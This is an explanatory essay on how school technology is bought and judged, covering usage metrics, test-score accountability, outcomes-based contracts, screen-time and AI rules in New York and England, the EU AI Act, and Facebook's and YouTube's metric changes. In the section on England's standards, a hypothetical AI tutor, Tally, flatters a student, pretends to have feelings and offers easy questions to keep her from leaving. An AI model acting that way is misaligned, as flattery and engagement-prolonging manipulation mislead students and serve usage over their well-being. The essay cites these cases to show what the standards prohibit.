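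CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), from an association of school technology leaders, surveyed 607 of them between January and March. It asked what information they require vendors to provide:

| Quality of the product | Districts that require information on it |
|---|---|
| Safe | 55% |
| Works with other systems | 46% |
| Usable | 45% |
| Has an evidence-based design | 41% |
| Accessible to all learners | 29% |
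| None of these | 31% |

The list doesn't explicitly include student well-being. More leaders found evidence difficult to achieve (28%) than any of the other four qualities, and 58% said they had too few staff to support the technology used in teaching. One leader complained that colleagues still bought products without researching them.

A small district has little chance of doing that research itself. Altavena (2026), in *The Ed Tech Email Flood*, asked five superintendents for the sales pitches they received by email on one day in March, and they sent her 90, from 79 companies. One of the five, Heidi Sipe, runs a district of 1,500 students in Oregon. If she gave a program to a random half of them, she would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if it were at least

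$$2.80\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{750}}\approx 0.14$$

standard deviations. Adjusting for last year's marks might bring that down to about 0.09, still slightly more than the Tennessee gain. For life satisfaction, the smallest difference she could reliably detect would be between a quarter and a third of a point, when a fall of a tenth would already matter. Deer Valley in Phoenix, with 31,000 students, has a technology team that questions developers about whether a product will fit, which is more than most small districts can manage, though it isn't a trial.

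Teachers might notice what a trial can't detect, but accounts of their influence differ. In the Tech & Learning survey, 59% of respondents named teaching staff as key influences on purchases. Coffey cites a 2023 Illinois survey in which 70% of teachers said they had no opportunity to give input on product choices. The accounts may differ because managers count informal conversations as influence when teachers don't.

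Federal guidance sorts evidence into four tiers, from strong trials down to a good rationale. The law behind it allows evidence on "student outcomes or other relevant outcomes", so a study of well-being could count, but the studies that maths vendors advertise are mostly about test scores. Holt complains that the rules set a minimum number of students, regardless of what share of all students they represent. A company with 10,000 licensed students could base its evidence on the 500 who practised most.

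Unused licences are much easier to find than weak evidence. Education Week (2019) reported that the data company BrightBytes analysed 48 districts and 393,000 students and found that a median of 30% of licences were never opened. In 98% of cases, students spent less than ten hours on the product between assessments. The data are from 2018, before schools adopted far more software during the pandemic. At Tally's price, 30% of 10,000 licences would waste $120,000 a year. The district can stop the waste by buying 3,000 fewer licences or by getting 3,000 more students to log in, and the vendor prefers the second option.

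Public auditors can add to the pressure. The Mississippi Office of the State Auditor sensibly told three school districts to use their expensive software or suspend the subscriptions. It also said that much of the software was proven highly effective for the few students who used it. If that proof came from comparing users with non-users, it has the same bias as the vendors' studies, and a district might respond by pushing reluctant students onto a program that does little for them.

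Districts also buy for reasons unrelated to usage or results. An Oklahoma audit, described in KGOU's *Audit of Hofmeister's education department finds no wrongdoing but highlights systemic problems* (2026), found that 103 districts and 243 schools had spent over $13 million on extra products from Imagine Learning. The state already supplied the company's products for two grades, and the auditors thought schools may have felt obliged to buy them for other grades.

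Some buyers look beyond usage and cost. ASCD, an association for educators, describes a district leader, Berger, who tracks usage and wants to cut software spending by 5% to 10%. He also consults a committee of students, and began comparing passive with active screen time after families raised concerns. A committee is an inexpensive way to learn that a popular program is making some students unhappy, although the unhappiest students are unlikely to be on it.

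### Schools judged by test scores

A district that ignored usage would probably still look at test scores, because states judge its schools by them. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more officials rely on a number for decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it was meant to monitor. Campbell's law resembles Goodhart's but puts more emphasis on damage to the work. Campbell thought test scores were useful indicators when teachers taught normally, but lost much of their value once raising them became the goal.

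In 1996 Chicago began holding back students in certain grades who scored too low on a standard test, and it put schools with very low scores on probation. Brian Jacob, in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), found that maths and reading scores then rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other large Midwestern cities. However, younger students did no better on a state exam without such consequences. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains came from skills specific to the test and from students trying harder. Schools also placed more students in special education, held some back early, and moved teaching away from science and social studies, which mattered less to their ratings.

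There is nothing wrong with students trying harder at maths, and without tests a city might never discover which schools were failing its poorest children. But the same students' results differed between the two exams, and a city that used only the first would have considered the results a success. Outright cheating is easier to recognise. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

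A school under this pressure passes it on to its suppliers. Suppose the head teacher's job depends on maths scores, and one version of Tally raises them by two points but makes students dread lessons. She has good reason to choose it over a version that does neither. She may dislike the choice, but she will have to explain low scores in public, and probably nobody will ask her whether students dread lessons.

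### The case for minutes and money

Defenders of usage and price can reply that both are easy to verify. An auditor can check an invoice, and two people who read the same log will count the same number of logins. Well-being has no agreed definition, students' answers depend on who will read them, and survey results can improve because the unhappiest students have left. If districts began asking for well-being, vendors would send Sipe many emails promising happier children, and a small company with a careful product could lose to a large one with better marketing. The pitches she receives already offer "transformative experiences" and "research-backed answers", and Altavena reports that companies now use AI to create products and write emails quickly.

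The multitask model supports part of this. Rewarding a company for a badly measured quantity makes its pay depend partly on luck and encourages it to manipulate the measure, so a district shouldn't pay bonuses for survey scores that the vendor collected itself. But the model also implies that when an important task is hard to measure, rewards for the tasks that compete with it should be weaker, so it doesn't support rewarding minutes of use instead.

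Usage figures can also mislead, even when the log is accurate. The vendor usually decides what counts as an active student and how many minutes to recommend. Jonathan Regino, a maths supervisor in Pennsylvania, told Korbey that students in his district had noticed that IXL repeated questions. They photographed the questions, rushed through once, then went through again and got 100%. Their logins, minutes and scores were all genuine. Price is also incomplete, because an invoice leaves out teachers' and parents' time.

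A district can keep the benefits of auditable measures without paying for minutes. It can use the logs to cancel licences that nobody opens, and otherwise leave practice time out of the renewal decision. It can also set limits on reminders sent after nine in the evening and homework sessions that run to three hours, which are just as easy to audit because the server that records minutes records them too. Holt suggests that schools pay vendors only for time used, which would save money on idle licences but strengthen the incentive to stretch sessions. If a vendor claims that its program makes students happier, the district can ask for a trial run by an outside researcher that counted every student who received a licence, including those who stopped using it.

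## Contracts, standards and laws that change the target

### Paying for results

A district can tie part of a vendor's fee to what students achieve rather than to minutes. The Southern Education Foundation, a non-profit in Atlanta, promotes this as outcomes-based contracting. *School districts share lessons, progress in Outcomes Based Contracting* (Glover, 2022) lists the foundation's first four districts as Denver, Duval County in Florida, Ector County in Texas and Fulton County near Atlanta. All four used these contracts to buy maths tutoring.

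The Southern Education Foundation's *Case Study Denver* (2023) describes Denver's $900,000 contract with a company that tutored 1,069 students online, in groups of up to four, during the school day. Of that price, $513,000 (57%) depended on outcomes. Denver was the only one of the districts to pay for social and emotional learning, which covers skills such as managing feelings and getting on with other people, and it gave this the same weight as academic growth. If that meant splitting the $513,000 evenly, about $240 per student depended on each.

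Sixty-four per cent of the students raised their maths scores. Without a comparison group this is weak evidence, because most students learn some maths in a year anyway. The case study gives no result for social and emotional learning. In Ector County, Education Week (2023) reported that test scores grew by up to a year and a half after online tutoring, and that the number of A-rated schools rose from three to seven between 2019 and 2022. "Up to" describes the best results rather than the average, and the tutoring contract covered only about the last year of that period.

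The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting, which now promotes these contracts, reports on its *Impact* page that there were 5 worth $7.2 million in 2022 and 46 worth $28 million in 2025. The share of the money that depended on outcomes rose from 31% to 42%. Its *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2026) adds that vendors achieved 56% of the contracted outcomes, up from 50% at the start. The increase could reflect better tutoring or easier targets.

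The best evidence so far comes from Krausen, Tanner and colleagues (2026), who studied eight districts for the research organisation WestEd, on the Center's behalf. As FutureEd's *What Happens When Tutoring and EdTech Vendors' Pay Depends on Student Results?* explains, they compared students who scored just below the cutoff for extra help, and received it, with similar students just above the cutoff who did not. They had hoped to evaluate ten programs but could evaluate only four, partly because some schools had filled empty places with students who weren't supposed to get tutoring. Three of the four raised achievement, while the fourth, which was meant to run for most of the year, lasted about two months.

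The largest reported gain was in one district's reading software. *Should Districts Pay Vendors Based on Student Outcomes?* (Klein, 2026) reports that second-graders were 28 percentage points more likely to reach proficiency, but older students had no similar gain.

These comparisons test the tutoring and software, not the contracts. Students on both sides of the cutoff were in districts that paid by results, so the study can't show whether the same vendor would have done worse for a flat fee. Each district also received about $80,000 in coaching from the Center, and that coaching might have improved attendance under any contract. Overall spending seemed similar to spending under ordinary contracts, and some vendors said they had lost money. In Klein's account, one vendor complained that its pay depended on things only the district controlled. *Exploring the Potentials of Outcomes-Based Contracting*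 (2025), an earlier interview study, reported the same worry, along with better cooperation between districts and vendors.

### Whether paying for test gains protects well-being

Suppose the district pays Tally's makers $20 per student, plus $30 for each student who reaches a target gain in maths. With one version of Tally, 60% of students reach the target and 3% come to dread maths. With a harsher version, 62% reach it and 12% come to dread maths. The district would pay an average of $38.00 per student for the first version and $38.60 for the second, so the company would earn more by switching to the harsher one. As in the multitask model, the contract rewards only one of two tasks, since it pays for gains in maths but not for keeping students from dreading it.

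Test gains are still a better target than minutes. A student so unhappy that she stops working will probably miss the target, which costs the company $30. But the target doesn't protect students' well-being when they learn and are harmed at the same time, as happens here. A single pass mark also gives the company little reason to help students who are far below it or already certain to reach it.

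Denver's answer was to pay for both outcomes, but a program of that size is too small to measure well-being precisely. Suppose a district pays a bonus if tutored students' life satisfaction rises by at least 0.05 points more than that of an equally large comparison group. With 1,069 students in each group and the standard deviation of 2 used earlier, the standard error is

$$2\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{1{,}069}}\approx 0.087$$

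A program with no effect would earn the bonus about 28% of the time, and one that raised life satisfaction by 0.1 would fail to earn it just as often. A district would do better to run the survey itself and use a bad result as a reason to investigate.

### Federal advice in the United States

On 20 August 2026 the US Department of Education encouraged schools to focus on the results of educational technology rather than its usage. In a letter, Assistant Secretary Kirsten Baesler advised states and districts to look for evidence of effectiveness, especially from randomised trials, when they buy or renew products. EdSurge's *Department of Education Issues Long-Awaited Edtech Guidance for States and Districts* (2026) reports that she also wants vendors to publish independent evaluations "whenever feasible". She praised Arkansas, Indiana, Louisiana, Michigan and Texas for exploring contracts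 that depend more on performance and less on usage.

*USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools* (Ellerson Ng, 2026) describes this advice as a non-binding resource, and nobody checks whether districts follow it. States can go further. Michigan now requires schools to use outcomes-based contracts to get money from a $50 million fund for online tutoring.

The outcomes in the letter are mainly academic. Vendors are supposed to improve their products using classroom evidence, parents' feedback and students' academic results, so only the parents' feedback is likely to reveal that a successful maths program is making children miserable. According to the Center for Outcomes Based Contracting's *U.S. Department of Education Releases Guidance on Responsible Use of Education Technology* (2026), the letter cites WestEd's research as evidence that these contracts improve cooperation between districts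 and vendors. The WestEd interviews support that claim but don't show that the contracts raise achievement.

### Limits on screen time

Baesler also argued against judging technology by how long students use it, just as many schools were starting to limit that time. K-12 Dive counted at least six states that introduced limits or bans in 2026. In June, Los Angeles banned school devices before second grade and set limits for every other grade, according to The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026).

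New York City followed on 2 September. Education Week's *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (2026) describes the rules:

| Grades | Individual school devices | AI that generates text or images for students |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | Banned | Banned for the school year |
| 3 to 5 | Recommended limit of 30 minutes a day | Banned for the school year |
| 6 to 8 | Recommended limit of 45 minutes a day | Banned for the school year |
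| 9 to 12 | No limit | Allowed in some supervised classes |

New York City's AI ban covers nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the city's total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city also bans chatbots that offer students emotional support in every grade. Some students with disabilities and some English learners are exempt from parts of the policy.

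A time limit is a constraint on platform engagement. If *T* is the number of minutes a student uses a program each day, a company that follows the limit for younger students solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad T(\pi)\le 30$$

The limit does not change the objective *J*, so a program can comply with it without being optimized for learning. If *J* counts minutes, the best policy keeps every student on the program for exactly 30 minutes. If *J* counts completed lessons, the company has a reason to make lessons shorter and easier. If *J* is the gain on an unaided test, the best policy teaches as much as possible within the limit.

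A limit may still improve what schools buy, because it makes minutes scarce. Thirty minutes a day is 150 minutes a week, so five products that each recommend 30 minutes a week would use up a fourth-grader's allowance. A teacher who wanted a sixth would have to drop one, and might ask which one students were learning least from. Less time on devices also leaves more for discussion, play and reading on paper. But the limit can't protect Leo's sleep, because his two minutes at midnight are far below it and he isn't at school.

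A screen limit also treats good and bad uses alike. Chalkbeat's *NYC's classroom device ban gets its first exception* reports that the ban threatened a large program in which people tutor young children in reading by video call, until the city made an exception. Nicole Barnes of the American Psychological Association told Education Week that you can't tell from screen time alone whether a child is solving a problem or passively watching. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the non-profit Digital Promise, worries that wealthier children will learn to use AI at home while poorer ones won't.

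It isn't clear who will enforce New York City's rules on AI and screen time in schools. The time limits are only recommendations, and officials gave few details about how they would check compliance, according to Chalkbeat's *Back to school means new AI and screen time limits in NYC* (2026). Some parents said the policy would help them set limits at home, a benefit that a study of classrooms would miss.

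It will be hard to tell whether the policy works. Every school started at once, so there is no comparison group within the city. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) also reports that officials admitted having little data on how much AI students were already using. The city could still learn something by trying different limits in randomly chosen schools next year and asking students about their sleep, friends and lessons.

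Even a large buyer can struggle to make vendors comply. Google refused to remove AI from the search tools that students use, and New York City found its own way to block it. By December, Google was planning to withdraw its search engine in the new year from schools that prohibited its AI tools, according to Chalkbeat's *Can your child still access Google AI on school devices?* (2026). The city's schools rely on Google Classroom, so leaving Google would be difficult.

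### England's standards for AI products

England's standards are more specific about how software should behave. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets standards for AI products used in schools and colleges. An update on 19 January 2026 added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. If Tally and Leo's app were chatbots built on language models, several of these sections would rule out some of their behaviour in the earlier examples.

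| What the program does | What the department expects instead |
|---|---|
| Tally writes "I really hope I helped today!" | No suggestion that the product has feelings, and no "I" statements outside role play |
| Tally praises a poor answer to improve Amira's mood | No flattery |
| The app warns Leo that he will lose his streak | No threats of loss, and no use of guilt or fear to motivate |
| Tally offers an easy question when Amira tries to leave | No change in responses when a learner tries to end a conversation |
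| Tally shows the full working when Amira asks | Hints first, and a full solution only after a genuine attempt |

Under the standards, a product should not exploit users by "designing interactions to prolong use, for increased engagement or revenue". It should have default time limits that students can't bypass, though a teacher can override them and record why. It should also look for signs of distress, such as talk of self-harm, a jump in use at night or repeated refusal to end a session, then direct the student to human help and alert the school's safeguarding lead where appropriate.

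These are constraints, so a company still has to choose what to maximise within them. Under one of them, prompts should stick to the learning task and not invite students to reveal personal feelings, which makes it harder to choose well-being as the target. A tutor that asked Amira how she felt after every session would probably break that rule, even if its makers wanted the answer only to improve her lessons. The school could run the survey separately, which would also stop the tutor from choosing the wording or timing.

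Monitoring has drawbacks too. Teachers are supposed to receive reports on how long each student uses a product and how personal the exchanges become, without seeing the content. The reports could reveal that a student is coming to depend on a chatbot, but they could also embarrass a student who had a single bad week. Distress detectors will also produce false alarms, for the same reasons Gaggle's alerts do.

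Schools mostly have to trust companies to comply with the standards. The department writes that it "expects" these features and that schools may find the standards helpful when they choose products. Some of the laws it refers to, such as those on data protection, are binding and have their own regulators. For the other requirements, companies can declare that they comply. Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026), whose product is for teachers, published a table of how it meets each standard.

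No published evidence yet shows that the new sections have changed students' lives, and people are still working out what some of them require. In its *Call for Submissions*, the University of Oxford asks for invented examples of products and conversations, which it and the department will use to illustrate the standards. A useful test would compare compliant and non-compliant versions of the same tutor, because a tutor that never says "I" might protect some children from becoming attached to it but annoy others.

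### European duties from December 2027

The EU's AI Act can force companies to act, whereas England's standards rely on their cooperation. The Act treats educational systems as high-risk if they decide admissions, judge what level of education someone should receive, watch for cheating in tests, or evaluate what students have learned. The last group includes systems that use the evaluation to steer a student's learning. Tally would probably count if a school used it, because it estimates Amira's mastery and chooses her next exercise accordingly. A program that only sends reminders or plans bus routes probably wouldn't.

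The maker of a high-risk system must identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, use suitable data, keep technical records, design the system so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after release. Public schools that use a high-risk system must assess its effects on fundamental rights. For educational systems, the maker normally checks its own compliance, but national authorities can investigate and fine companies that break the rules.

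Companies can keep any objective if they manage its risks. Losing sleep night after night is plausibly a health risk, so Tally's makers might have to check for it. A company could more easily argue that dreading maths is not a health risk. The law may protect students best against serious harm and do little about a year of ordinary unhappiness.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date for educational systems to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review. So there is no evidence yet of how well they work. The ban on inferring students' emotions from their faces or voices already applies.

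### Measuring a product's effect on well-being

IEEE 7010-2020 deals more directly with well-being. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association, published it as a recommended practice for anyone who builds or runs an automated system. It brings together hundreds of existing measures, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, and proposes a way to estimate what a product change does to people. The company measures well-being (*W*) before and after the change, both in users and in people who don't use the product, and calculates

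$$\hat\tau=(W_{\text{users, after}}-W_{\text{users, before}})-(W_{\text{others, after}}-W_{\text{others, before}})$$

Suppose students who use Tally fall from 7.2 to 7.0 in life satisfaction during exam season, while other students fall from 7.1 to 6.8. The estimate is −0.2 − (−0.3), or a gain of 0.1. Looking only at Tally's students would have suggested that the new version did harm.

The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the change. If Tally's students go to schools with easier exams, Tally may not have caused the gain of 0.1. Random assignment avoids this problem and is easy for a company that controls which version each student sees. The IEEE method is more useful when a whole district has already switched.

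Companies decide whether to follow the practice. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, called the method promising but found no published example of it.

### Facebook, YouTube and Stray's four steps

Jonathan Stray proposed a process for companies that want to change what they optimise. They identify and involve the people their system affects, choose a measure of well-being with them, use it to judge managers or train algorithms, and then check the results and revise the measure. He suggests starting with established measures because experts have debated them for years. He includes managers because a team judged on well-being might remove a feature altogether, which an algorithm that only ranks content can't do.

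Stray based this partly on two companies that had tried something similar. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told Facebook's product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. Research suggested that talking with friends online was better for people than passively scrolling. Facebook surveyed thousands of people about what they found meaningful, and its engineers built a model to predict which posts would lead to such interactions. Facebook said changes to its video recommendations and other parts of the product had reduced time spent by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day.

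The company was therefore willing to give up a lot of use, at least for a while. But Stray found no sign that it had asked users about the new aim, and the company published no results on their well-being.

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents that showed what happened next. Facebook's point system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment, so two strangers who exchanged ten furious comments could produce as many points as 300 likes. Staff warned that publishers and political parties were posting angrier material because it spread further. Facebook later reduced the weight of some of these signals for political posts. The original idea about friends may well have been right, but comments were a poor proxy for it.

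YouTube replaced video views with watch time as its main goal. Its engineers then looked for changes that added as little as 0.2% to watch time, and found about 150 of them in 2016. From 2015 the company also surveyed viewers about their satisfaction, and it later added satisfaction measures to its recommendation system.

YouTube once stopped recommending lurid, tabloid-style videos. Watch time in the affected group was down by half a percent after three weeks, but had recovered and was rising after three months. A company that judged changes only by a three-week usage test would have rejected this one. Satisfaction with a video, like Leo's five stars for his language app, is still very different from well-being.

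YouTube has kept its viewer surveys. In 2021 its vice-president of engineering, Cristos Goodrow, wrote that viewers rate videos from one to five stars and that the company counts only videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model predicts how viewers who aren't surveyed would rate the videos.

Elsewhere, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) reports that companies still reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and calls for designs that serve users' long-term interests. A new research project described by the Social Science Research Council has worked with Meta's staff on a version of Facebook's feed that responds to feedback from users who, unlike Facebook's users in 2018, chose to take part.

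An educational company has some advantages over Facebook. It usually knows which school each student attends, it can arrange a survey through the school, and it doesn't have to deal with political parties trying to game its rankings. Its weakness is that the students usually aren't the customers.

### Who should choose the measure

Software could let each student set her own goals, but someone would still have to choose the defaults for students who don't. People who run recommendation systems told a Partnership on AI workshop that only one or two per cent of users ever adjust a control.

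Vendors know what their products can measure, but they also have the most to gain from choosing a measure that makes those products look good. Teachers can see how children behave in class, though they may prefer a measure that doesn't reflect badly on their lessons. Parents know how a child sleeps and whether she cries over homework, but not how she gets on at school. Governments can make everyone use the same measure, but they can also abandon it. American officials proposed dropping PISA's question about life satisfaction. New York City has reversed its AI policy twice within four years, first blocking ChatGPT, then welcoming AI, and now restricting it again.

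Students know most about how a program feels to use, and some have helped write the rules. Before England updated its standards, Connected by Data ran student discussions called "Have Your Say". Davies writes in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026) that many of the changes reflect what the students said. He has a stake in this claim because he published it on Connected by Data's own site, but slides in the Department for Education's *Generative AI in Education* (2025) also set students' views beside the new standards. The Barcelona students also asked to add their own recommendations to the Well-being Journey.

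New York's group of about 70 people, which will help shape next year's policy, also includes students. Their influence will depend partly on how many there are and whether officials consult them before deciding. Boston's families objected to new school times only after they saw what the plan meant for their own children, so the New York group needs to see concrete cases, such as a fourth-grader's week under each proposed limit.

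Stray describes a method that gives each group a share of the decision. Researchers asked the donors, drivers and charities in a food-delivery network how they would trade off driving time against need, built a model of each person's preferences, and used the models to vote on where each donation should go. A school could do the same with versions of Tally, letting students, parents and teachers each weigh learning against dread and lost sleep. The vote would still need limits, because a majority might accept a version that made a few children miserable.

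The main objection to local choice is that it makes products hard to compare. If Amira's district asks about dread of maths and the next district asks about sleep, neither can learn much from the other's results. A vendor could also quote whichever district's survey made its product look best.

Small districts have another reason to agree on a question. The life-satisfaction trial described earlier needs about 6,280 students on each version, and a district of 1,500 students can supply only 750 per version. Nine such districts could run the trial together, but only if they all asked the same question.

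A sensible compromise is for a public body that includes students to choose a short set of common questions, and for each school to add a few of its own. For example, every school might ask about life satisfaction, sleep and dread of lessons, and a school with many new arrivals might also ask whether students have someone to sit with at lunch. Vendors would not choose the common questions or collect the answers.

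The common questions will sometimes need to change, because companies will learn to improve the answers without improving students' lives. Stray wants companies to keep revising their measures for this reason, but each revision makes it harder to compare this year's results with last year's. Schools can reduce this problem by asking both sets of questions for a year, which would also show whether vendors that did well on the old set still do well on the new one.
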